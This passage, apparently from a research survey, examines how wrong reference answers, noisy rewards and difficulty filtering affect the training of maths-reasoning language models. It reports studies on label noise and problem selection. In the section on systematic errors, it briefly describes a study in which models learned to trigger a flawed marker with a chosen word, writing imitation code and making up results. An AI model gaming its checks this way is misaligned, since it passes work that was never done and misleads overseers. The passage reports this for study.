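If a random sample of 100 problems contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate of the whole set is still about 3%, at 95% confidence. This is because, if a share e of the set is faulty, the chance that all 100 problems are sound is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is 2.95%. For a sample of n problems with no errors, the limit is about 3/n, so it takes about 300 problems to bring it down to 1%. One error in 100 raises the limit to 4.7%, and two errors raise it to 6.2%.

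Zhu and Kang used this rule to check the GPT-5 judge that helped clean their data. They inspected 100 random cases, added the judge's errors to its instructions, ran it again and drew a new sample. The judge made no errors in the final 100 cases, so its error rate is at most 3% with 95% confidence. A 3% error rate would still mean about 380 mistakes in their final set of 12,769 problems.

The timing of an audit matters as much as its size, because selecting problems by difficulty can raise the share that are faulty. Suppose 300 of 10,000 problems are faulty, and a difficulty filter keeps the 2,000 on which the solver does worst. If all 300 are among them, the error rate rises from 3% to 15%, and an audit before the filter would miss the increase. A system that writes new problems throughout training needs repeated audits, because the share of valid problems can fall from one round to the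 next. How large a sample is worth checking depends on how much a given error rate harms the trained model.

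## How much wrong answers harm the trained model

How much wrong answers harm a model depends on whether developers use the problems for SFT or RLVR. In SFT, the model learns from a whole written solution, and much of a wrong solution may still be sound. In RLVR, training reinforces the model's own attempts based only on whether they match the reference answer. Researchers have mostly tested the two methods separately, and the results differ too much to set one tolerable error rate for both.

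### Copying wrong solutions

The best-known evidence that SFT tolerates errors comes from *OpenMathInstruct-2* (Toshniwal, Du et al., 2025), which describes a dataset that NVIDIA released in 2024. The researchers had Llama-3.1-405B write solutions to 6,500 problems from MATH, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. They started with 128,000 solutions that all reached the right final answer, some through faulty steps. Four model-based filters removed 6% to 12% of the solutions. The trained model scored between 43.0% and 43.8% with the filters and 43.6% without them. The filters were rough: the researchers checked 20 rejected solutions by hand and found that only about 60% were wrong.

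They therefore added errors on purpose, either by mixing in solutions with wrong final answers or by pairing correct solutions with unrelated problems. In sets of at least 256,000 examples, wrong answers in up to 20% of the solutions had little or no effect. Mismatched solutions did little harm even at 40%.

Other choices affected scores more than wrong answers did. With the same number of solutions per problem, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% after training on its own solutions and 37.9% after training on the larger model's. With the total fixed at 256,000 examples, increasing the number of different problems from 1,000 to 6,500 raised the score by 10.5 points.

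The 20% figure doesn't apply directly to wrong reference answers. A set of 256,000 solutions to 6,500 problems has about 39 solutions per problem, so an average of 31 correct ones remain when a fifth are wrong. If the reference answer itself is wrong, a filter that compares final answers keeps the solutions that share the mistake and discards the correct ones, so the model is trained on no correct solutions to that problem.

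Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that mistakes did more harm in a training set with one solution per problem. They sorted real mistakes made by OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, into six types and wrote a program to plant such mistakes in GSM8K solutions. In the problem about Janet's eggs, for example, the program could change the 3 eggs she eats to 5, so that the first step becomes 16 − 5 − 4 = 7 and the final answer changes from $18 to $14. They varied the type and position of the mistake, whether the final answer agreed with the working, and the share of corrupted solutions, which gave 361 training sets, including the clean one.

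After SFT alone, average accuracy fell steadily from 43.6% with clean solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Training every model with GRPO on GSM8K's correct answers then raised average accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption, and the worst corrupted set ended only 1.8 points below the clean one. A model's score after SFT barely predicted its score after GRPO.

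GRPO reached 69.3% even after SFT on just eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Clean SFT on the full set led to 60.7%, and GRPO without any SFT reached only 35.0%. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly teaches the layout of an answer and that reinforcement learning supplies the reasoning. Layout did matter in their test, because the marking program required an exact format.

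These results cover one small model and primary-school problems. The reference answers were correct throughout GRPO, so the experiment shows that good reference answers can repair the effects of bad solutions. It doesn't test bad reference answers. This gap matters because a synthetic set often uses the same answers to filter solutions for SFT and to mark attempts in RLVR.

### What a wrong reference answer rewards

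Suppose a solver makes eight attempts at the hexagon problem, where the right answer is 9 but the reference answer of 15 wrongly includes the sides. GRPO assigns these advantages:

| Solver's answer | Rollouts | Advantage if the reference is 9 | Advantage if the reference is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 12 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With the wrong reference answer of 15, training makes the solver more likely to count the sides and less likely to use the reasoning that led to 9. If none of the eight rollouts gives 15, every reward is zero and the problem only wastes computing time.

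In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label *active* if the model can produce it and *inactive* if it can't. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, varying the share of wrong labels. Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six maths tests.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Average after training, inactive labels | Average after training, active labels |
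|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Active labels did more damage at every level, although between 30% and 70% the difference was under two points. At 90%, they left the model worse than before training. The experiment is harsher than ordinary training on a faulty dataset because the researchers took the active labels from the model's current wrong answers throughout training. In a fixed dataset, a wrong label can stop matching the model's mistakes as the model changes.

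Yang and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Early in training, accuracy on mislabelled problems rose about as fast as on correctly labelled ones, because the model could apply what it learned from the correctly labelled problems. After a few passes through the data, their software therefore replaces a label with the model's most frequent answer if that answer has been growing more common and was also usually the most frequent in earlier passes. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average from 35.5% to 41.9% for active labels and from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive ones. The method can't correct a mistake that the model makes more and more often, since that answer would pass both tests.

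### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported results that seemed to make label quality almost irrelevant. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the improvement on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues give these gains:

| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 points |
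| Matching a majority-vote label | 27.1 points |
| Matching an incorrect label | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 points |
| Using the required answer format | 13.8 points |

Their explanation for the random-reward result involves GRPO's cap on each update, which is relative to a token's current probability. With a cap of 20%, a token at 60% can rise to 72%, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that this strengthens the model's existing habits, and that one of Qwen's habits, reasoning in the style of computer code, happens to help with maths. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the same training, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

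Other researchers suspected that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training on newly generated calculations, the model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

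However, memorised test problems can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. It compared two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data. Both versions trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. Over the 16 runs that used the earlier version's attempts, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, so a striking result from random rewards may come from a lucky run.

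### Cleaning the wrong labels

Of these cases, incorrect labels are the most similar to a faulty synthetic set. Shao and colleagues took their incorrect labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers to DeepScaleR problems, keeping the answers that didn't match the reference. Zhu and Kang had to clean these labels because at least 16% of them were correct.

Zhu and Kang then trained the same model on the cleaned wrong labels. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems, which come from an easier American contest. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. When they varied the share of wrong labels, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and every share in between also lowered the score.

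The training records fit the hexagon example. Because the wrong labels were the model's own earlier mistakes, it could reproduce them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its solutions also became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 after clean training. With several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

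Zhu and Kang's model still improved on its original score when it had one attempt per problem, so their description of the noise as "destructive" is fair as a comparison with clean training. If the clean gain was about the same as the 29 points that Shao and colleagues reported, a nine-point loss leaves a gain of about 20. Most of the gain on MATH-500 must therefore come from something other than the correct labels hidden in the original set, such as learning the answer format or using skills and memorized material the model already had. A developer who compares a model only with its untrained version could easily miss the damage from bad labels.

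Random labels were much worse: when the researchers used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its original score. This is surprising, because Yang and colleagues found that labels a model can't produce are fairly harmless. The results may differ because a model's answer sometimes matches a random whole number by chance. If 1 of 16 rollouts does so, it gets an advantage of +3.87, and no correctly labelled problems counteract the effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, at least a tenth of the labels were still correct.

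Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO with half the labels wrong:

- **Dr. GRPO** removes the division by the standard deviation.
- **DAPO** discards groups with identical rewards and loosens the upper cap on updates.
- **TIS** adds a correction for differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them.
- **SAPO** adapts the cap on each update.
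- **PGFC** adjusts the training signal for a known error rate.

None of the methods beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary GRPO with correct labels. PGFC failed even though the researchers gave it the true error rate. It assumes that errors occur independently of the problem, but a problem with a wrong label keeps that label every time the model attempts it.

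Human errors had a similar effect. Researchers took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions for models to turn into database queries, and had to correct 62% of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones.

### Why some models tolerate more

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found less harm from labels that were also systematically wrong. They replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models scored close to those trained on clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, deteriorated once 50% of labels were wrong.

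The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 12,769 from DeepScaleR | 2,048 from Skywork-OR1 |
| Wrong label | One of the model's wrong answers, rechecked | The model's most frequent wrong answer |
| Selection by difficulty | None beyond the model having answered wrongly | Model solved 1 to 15 of 16 attempts |
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for maths | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
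| Main conclusion drawn from | Distance from clean training | Whether training still brings gains |

The results conflict little at low error rates. A loss of 1.5 points at 10% errors would look "close" to clean training on most graphs. The difference is harder to dismiss at 50% to 70%, though a model can keep most of its gain and still finish several points behind one trained on clean data. Selecting problems by difficulty may also have helped, since every problem was within the model's ability and each correctly labelled one was therefore likely to provide a useful signal.

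Models may look more tolerant of wrong answers than they are because some answers labeled wrong are right. If a problem has several valid answers and the reference gives only one, the model's most frequent "wrong" answer has a good chance of being right. Zhu and Kang found this fault in the earlier set.

Rahman and colleagues have stronger evidence on why models differ. Llama's reward during maths training barely changed with the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising answers, right or wrong. Many of its correct answers also came after reasoning that didn't support them. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of maths text, with SFT on about 43,500 problems with full reasoning. It then improved clearly in RLVR even with 70% of the labels wrong. With the same SFT but no extra maths text, it didn't improve meaningfully at that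 error rate. So a model's tolerance of wrong labels depends on its earlier training in the subject and isn't a fixed property of Qwen or Llama.

### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define an error as *random* if, once we know whether an attempt is correct, the chance of a marking error doesn't depend on the problem or on what the model wrote. A *systematic* error does depend on them. For random errors, the difference in average reward between right and wrong attempts is

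$$J = 1 - \text{share of wrong attempts accepted} - \text{share of right attempts rejected}.$$

If marking rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. Correct attempts still receive higher rewards on average, so the model still improves, but more slowly. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information about correctness, and below 0 they favour wrong answers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems with random marking errors. Scores fell on average by no more than 1 point at error rates up to 20% and by about 2 points at 30%, although the uncertainty in the results allows for larger drops.

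Systematic errors can do much more damage if the model learns to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums of decimal numbers and had the marking program accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the result, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Such an error can ruin training even if it is rare at first, because the model learns to trigger it more often.

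A low average error rate can also mislead, because a wrong reference answer affects the marking every time the model meets that problem. In the hexagon problem, the marking rejects every right attempt and accepts two of the three wrong ones, so J is 1 − 2/3 − 1 = −2/3. The average J over a mostly correct set is still positive, but training on this problem favours wrong answers. The model usually can't turn a single wrong label into a trick that works on every problem, which is probably why Zhu and Kang saw performance fall gradually rather than collapse at moderate error rates. If many labels share a mistake, such as leaving out the empty set, the model could learn the mistake and repeat it on new problems.

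The wrong answers in synthetic sets are mostly systematic. Majority voting gives a wrong label when a model repeats the same mistake, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. A solver from the same family as the model that produced the answers is therefore more likely to match the wrong labels. Errors from a faulty program or a much stronger teacher may be harder for the solver to reproduce, so more of them will only waste computing time.

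The share of wrong labels also differs from the share of wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on its own majority-vote labels. At the start, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong label either and so correctly earned no reward. Wrong rewards become more common as more of the attempts settle on the same mistake.

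Zhu and Kang's results allow a rough estimate of how many points a model would lose at the error rate found in an audit. If the loss is proportional to the error rate below 10%, a model trained on a set with 3% wrong answers would lose about half a point. For a set with 15% wrong answers, interpolating linearly between their results at 10% and 100% gives a loss of about 2 points. These estimates come from one 7-billion-parameter model that had already had a great deal of maths training. Models with less maths training could lose considerably more. There is also little evidence for other model families, since 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used Qwen.

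## Measuring difficulty and selecting problems the model can learn from

A well-posed problem with a correct reference answer is still useless for training if the model always solves it or never does. Developers therefore estimate how hard each problem is before they train on it. They need to know how often the model being trained solves the problem under the conditions of that training run, so a problem that helps one model may not help another.

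### Four measures of difficulty

The most direct measure is the pass rate. A solver attempts the problem several times, and a program counts how often the final answer matches the reference answer. Developers also use the length of a model's solution, a model's rating of the problem, and classifiers trained to predict difficulty. If a typical solution takes 10,000 tokens, the costs per problem are roughly as follows:

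| Measure | Tokens generated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate over 8 attempts | 80,000 | A wrong reference answer looks like difficulty |
| Length of one solution | 10,000 | Confusing or contradictory problems also produce long solutions |
| A model's rating | A few hundred at most | The rating may follow the wording |
| Trained classifier | 1 or none | The classifier may not suit a different solver |

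Difficulty measures that are easy to compute agree with one another better than with actual results. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a language model wrote 378 data science questions and labelled a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard. It mostly gave the harder labels to questions with longer text. Students all gave the right answer to about 70% of the questions they took.

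*Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were poor at directly judging how hard maths questions are for school pupils. Their predictions improved when they role-played a classroom of pupils at different levels, and models that were weaker at maths predicted better. Both experiments concern difficulty for people, which can differ from difficulty for a model.

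Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty for models in six test sets. They took the results of thousands of models from a public leaderboard and fitted a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}},$$

where θ is the model's ability and β is the problem's difficulty. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a problem of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The length of the stored answer had a rank correlation of 0.56 with difficulty in MATH, but −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 in GSM8K and −0.08 in MATH. Length may therefore help to rank problems within one collection without being safe to use on another.

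Wording can also change the result. *RIDE* (2025) tested models on reworded problems that should have been no harder for people, and the models did significantly worse. However, GPT-5 judged fewer than half of the questions from the project's rewriting models to be correct, so faulty problems may explain some of the drop.

A classifier can learn to judge difficulty from examples. Pei and colleagues used one called AdaptThink to find hard problems. Its judgments largely agree with solution length, since most of the problems it marks as easy have very short solutions. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) instead uses a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts difficulty from a model's internal activations after it has read a problem. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for people on American contest problems, and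 0.58 with difficulty for other models on GSM8K. Part of that gap may be due to the different problem sets. When a small model was trained with GRPO, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate over the course of training, while the probe for model difficulty became less accurate.

A difficulty measure that takes little compute is reasonable for initially filtering millions of problems. The final selection for RLVR needs pass rates, because they determine whether a problem gives any training signal.

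### When a group of rollouts gives a signal

Because GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all the same, a useful group must contain at least one match with the reference answer and at least one miss. For N independent attempts with pass rate p, the chance of all matches is p^N and the chance of all misses is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
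|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% | 47% |

At a pass rate of 0.01, only about one group of eight in 13 gives a signal. More attempts help, but they cost more.

*DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to decide which problems to emphasise. A developer chooses τ, the largest acceptable chance that a group of N attempts will be all right or all wrong. For hard problems, almost all such groups are all wrong, so the lower limit on the success rate p is where (1 − p)^N = τ, which gives p = 1 − τ^(1/N). For τ = 10% and eight attempts, the lower limit is 0.25, and by symmetry the upper limit is 0.75. With 16 attempts, the band widens to between 0.13 and 0.87.

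Developers use quite different bands. Rahman and colleagues applied their band of 1 to 15 successes in 16 attempts to each model separately. Their smaller models never solved the graph puzzles in 16 attempts, so the researchers trained only the larger ones on those puzzles. *P1-VL* (2026), which trains models on physics problems with images, removes problems with a pass rate above 0.7 and then lowers this limit as training goes on.

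There is some evidence that having a filter matters more than its exact limits. *QUBRIC* (2026) uses a band of 20% to 50% for tasks that a model marks against written criteria. Removing the filter lowered the score on a set of hard prompts by 6.8 points. Of three bands tested, 10% to 30% did worst overall, but it left only 3,500 examples, compared with about 8,000 for the standard band. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of harder problems from that of fewer problems.

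A small selected set sometimes works about as well as a larger one. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on just eight problems from their band, and its MATH-500 score rose by 32 points before the training reward levelled off. Training on 2,048 problems had shown no clear advantage by that point. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format. Llama models, however, needed at least 512 problems to improve meaningfully on new problems.

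### How reliable a pass rate is

A pass rate from a few attempts is a rough estimate. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row (0.95⁸ = 0.66). A developer would then discard the problem as unsolvable.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, calculated how much this matters for a whole set of problems. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,023 MATH problems, and called a problem hard if its pass rate was at most 10%. They measured the same model's pass rates twice and calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two hard sets, which is 1 if the sets are identical.

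| Attempts per problem | Predicted overlap between the two hard sets |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | about 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |

The researchers registered their predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before measuring, and the measured overlaps were about 0.03 higher than predicted. These numbers depend on how many problems lie near the limit, so another model or problem set would need a different number of attempts.

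How a developer combines the attempts also matters. When Chakma and colleagues pooled 128 attempts into one estimate, two measurements had an overlap of 0.88. When they split the same number into four blocks of 32 and required a problem to look hard in every block, the overlap fell to 0.79. Repeating a rough test and keeping only the problems that look hard every time favours the very hardest ones, rather than giving a cleaner version of the same set.

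Zero successes are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. Of 218 problems that earned no reward in at least one of five training runs, the model solved 116 at least once in a later test with 128 attempts. But noisy difficulty labels don't necessarily ruin training. In one comparison, two selection rules that removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal produced models that differed by less than one point, though the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

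### Selecting before or during training

If a developer selects problems before training, the solver attempts each one several times and the software stores the results. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) points out that these attempts can often stop early. For example, one success is enough to confirm that a model sometimes solves a problem.

The alternative is *dynamic sampling*, in which the software discards uninformative groups during training and samples more problems until it has filled a batch. The selection always reflects the current model, but it can discard most of the rollouts. If 12% of the problems give mixed groups and each batch needs 32 of them, the model has to attempt about 267 problems eight times each, and training uses 256 of the roughly 2,100 rollouts.

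Selection before training avoids most of this waste at first, but it goes out of date as the model improves. The model may soon always solve problems at the easy end of the band, while those at the hard end may become more useful and even discarded ones may become solvable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that models learned to solve some problems that they had failed 256 times before training, although they later lost the ability to solve some of these.

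*Magistral* (2025) measures difficulty twice. Mistral Large 2 attempted each problem 16 times, and the developers removed those it never solved or solved too often. They then repeated the measurement with a stronger model trained with reinforcement learning, to keep hard problems whose difficulty the first measurement had got wrong.

A developer can also combine the two approaches. The planning project filters its data before training, then filters the remaining data again with later versions of the model. *RLPR* (2025), whose rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, discards problems whose rewards vary too little between attempts. The cut-off follows a moving average of this variation, because the typical amount changes during training.

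### Whether SFT needs the same band

The mixed-group formula doesn't apply to SFT, because a student model can learn from a teacher's solution to a problem the student never solves on its own. But the teacher still has to solve the problem correctly, and the student has to be able to learn from the solution.

Pei and colleagues found that a solver scored higher after training on hard problems than on a larger number of easy ones. Training on 192,000 hard problems gave an average of 56.6% over five tests, compared with 48.9% for 366,000 easy problems. Training on all 558,000 gave 59.2%, so the easy problems may still have helped.

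Kordi and colleagues found no such general advantage for hard data. They divided each of their six sets into ten groups by difficulty and fine-tuned models on one group at a time. Models did best on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. On groups of very different difficulty, they sometimes did worse than before training. Neither the easiest nor the hardest groups improved performance across the whole range.

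The different tests probably explain much of the disagreement. Pei and colleagues tested mostly on hard contests, while Kordi and colleagues tested on problems of every difficulty. In Pei and colleagues' results, more hard training problems kept raising scores on the AIME but not on MATH-500.

Filtering can also remove variety. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers problems with images, found that selecting by difficulty and removing very short solutions each lowered performance after SFT, so it kept all 583,000 examples. *OpenThoughts* (2025), by contrast, had too many questions to train on them all and found that selection helped. Choosing questions with the longest model-written answers worked best for maths and science, while selecting by a model's difficulty ratings worked best for programming.

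*Vela* (2026) keeps tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8, a band similar to those in RLVR. It then accepts a written solution only if the solution scores higher than the task's average. However, most of the evidence for SFT favours a range of difficulties, with more weight on the level the developer wants to improve.

### Wrong answers among the hardest problems

The main danger in selecting by difficulty is that problems with wrong reference answers also look hard, because the solver rarely matches those answers. Suppose a set contains 900 sound problems and 100 with wrong reference answers. After several attempts at each problem, the solver has never matched the reference on 45 of the sound problems and 90 of the faulty ones. If a developer keeps only these 135 problems, the share of wrong answers rises from a tenth to two thirds. SAND-Math's difficulty filter selects problems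 in this way.

Requiring at least one match with the reference answer reverses the effect. It leaves 855 sound problems and 10 faulty ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1.2%. It also discards the 45 sound problems that the solver couldn't solve, which might have been among the most valuable for a stronger model.

For RLVR, a developer would also remove the problems that the solver always gets right. Suppose there are 655 of these among the sound problems. The result then depends on whether the solver makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the reference answers:

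| | Never matches | Sometimes matches | Always matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound problems | 45 | 200 | 655 |
| Wrong answers, few shared mistakes | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong answers, many shared mistakes | 30 | 60 | 10 |

If the models share few mistakes, the middle column contains 200 sound problems and 10 faulty ones, an error rate of 4.8%. If they share many, it contains 200 sound problems and 60 faulty ones, an error rate of 23%, so the filter has more than doubled the original error rate.

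In the hexagon problem, for example, two of the solver's eight attempts matched the wrong reference answer, so the measured pass rate of 25% would make the problem look hard but learnable.

A second solver can help with both kinds of error. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) measures pass rates with a weak and a strong model, giving each model 16 attempts per problem. It removes problems as too easy if the weak model solves them at least 15 times, and as possibly faulty if the strong model never solves them. But both models come from the Qwen family, so the second gives less protection against shared mistakes than a model from another family would.

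With more attempts, the solver can solve some very hard problems, but this doesn't explain why it fails on the rest. *P1-VL* uses 72 attempts per problem and still treats a pass rate of zero as a sign of either difficult reasoning or a malformed question. If the unsolved problems are valuable, a developer can have people check them first. In the example, this means reading 135 problems instead of 1,000.

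### Making new problems when few are useful

A filter can only choose from existing problems, and fewer of them remain useful as training continues. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours. Only about 25% of its 136,000 training problems still led to both right and wrong attempts.

Their remedy was to turn proofs, textbook answers and code without tests into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 hides several important steps of a solution and writes plausible but wrong alternatives. In a proof that √2 is irrational, for example, it might hide the steps showing that the numerator and denominator are both even. The solver chooses the missing passage, so the marking program only has to compare letters.

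About 70% of the 700,000 new questions gave mixed results, meaning that the solver succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. This figure overstates how many are useful, because guessing also produces mixed results. A solver that guessed at random among nine options would get mixed results in 85% of groups of 16 attempts. Fewer options made the questions too easy, because the model could often eliminate the wrong ones.

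The new questions improved training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had averaged 71.7% on six maths tests. Further training on the old problems lowered its average to 70.4%, while adding the new questions raised it to 73.8%. Most of the tests were not multiple choice, so the model had learned more than the question format.

*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, October 2026) starts from problems that a particular model can't solve. The researchers pooled about 78,000 maths problems from four open collections and had gpt-oss-120b attempt each one eight times, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per response. The model solved 12.2% of the problems on some attempts but not others, failed every attempt on 6.3%, and solved the rest every time, so about 88% gave no training signal.

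A smaller experiment suggests that most of the corpus was unnecessary. In a sample of 6,922 problems with the same distribution of difficulty, 862 had mixed results. Training on only those 862 gave a higher score than training on all 6,922.

Whether a problem was classified as never, sometimes or always solved depended on both the model and the response limit. The test used 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano didn't always solve. Switching from GPT-5-nano to gpt-oss-120b changed the category of 32.3% of them. For gpt-oss-120b, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens reduced the share it never solved from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many of the apparently hard problems had only needed longer responses.

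### How MagicBeanStalk breaks problems down

The researchers first checked whether easier problems could teach the missing skills. They took 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed without running out of tokens. For each, they gave the model one simpler problem with a worked solution as an example. The model then solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average pass rate rose from 0% to 46.9%.

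Here is a much easier problem than the real seeds, to illustrate the method:

> How many divisors of 10! are perfect squares?

Since 10! = 2⁸ × 3⁴ × 5² × 7, a square divisor can use 2 to the power 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, with three choices for 3 and two for 5. The answer is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. MagicBeanStalk would work on such a problem in the following steps:

1. **Solve the seed.** Models from a pool of five teachers attempt the problem until one reaches the known answer.
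2. **Break it down.** A teacher writes two or three easier problems that cover the skills needed. Here, one might ask for the prime factors of 10!, and another for the number of square divisors of 2⁸ × 3⁴.
3. **Test the parts.** A student model that failed the seed tries it again with the easier problems and their solutions as examples. If no student improves, the teacher tries another breakdown. The software can break down the parts again, to a depth of three.
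4. **Write harder parts.** For the smallest problems, a teacher writes harder variants. One might ask for the prime factors of 12!/6!, and another for the number of divisors of 2⁶ × 3³ that are perfect cubes.
5. **Put them together.** A teacher combines the new parts in the same way as in the seed. This might give "How many divisors of 12!/6! are perfect cubes?" Since 12!/6! = 2⁶ × 3³ × 5 × 7 × 11, there are three choices for the power of 2 and two for the power of 3, so the answer is 6.
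6. **Measure the result.** The software keeps a problem only if the model in training solves it between one and seven times in eight, with at least one correct solution that finishes within the response limit.

The test in step 3 removes many breakdowns. In one check, only six of the 22 breakdowns that a teacher had verified as correct helped a student solve the original problem.

The obvious alternative to MagicBeanStalk is direct synthesis, in which a teacher model is given the hard seed and its solution and asked for new problems that use the same skills. MagicBeanStalk produced at least one usable problem for 74.7% of about 1,250 seeds that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times, compared with 43.8% for direct synthesis. Problems from direct synthesis often used the seed's methods but otherwise differed little from it. GPT-5.6 gave 3.0% of them high marks for both novelty and use of the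 seed's reasoning, compared with 19.7% of MagicBeanStalk's. Most of MagicBeanStalk's problems therefore also missed a high mark on at least one of the two.

MagicBeanStalk needs far more compute per problem, about 223,000 tokens per seed in one test. For 28 of the 64 seeds, it produced a problem that was new, used the same reasoning as the seed and had suitable difficulty. Direct synthesis did so for 13, even with slightly more tokens.

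### Results and the effect of the response limit

The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b with GRPO on several sets, limiting each response to 16,000 tokens, and tested it on eight sets of maths problems. Before training, it averaged 61.2% on these tests.

| Training problems | Average after training |
|---|---|
| All 78,000 existing problems | 62.3% |
| Golden Goose questions | 63.1% |
| Direct synthesis, filtered | 66.8% |
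| Existing problems, filtered | 67.0% |
| MagicBeanStalk | 69.8% |

Filtering alone provides most of the improvement over the full corpus, and MagicBeanStalk added another 2.8 points. The comparison does not test Golden Goose fairly, because the researchers used its published questions without filtering them for gpt-oss-120b.

The training sets in the table also differ in size. In a separate comparison with roughly equal numbers of problems, training on MagicBeanStalk's problems gave an average of 69.2% on four contests, compared with 65.3% for training on the seeds themselves and 63.9% for direct synthesis. This is stronger evidence than the table that the way the method writes problems matters.

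The advantage shrank when the trained models could write longer responses. These averages come from a separate evaluation on the same eight tests:

| Training problems | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 24,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.7% | 61.3% | 72.5% | 75.9% |
| Existing problems, filtered | 54.0% | 67.1% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Direct synthesis, filtered | 54.2% | 66.4% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
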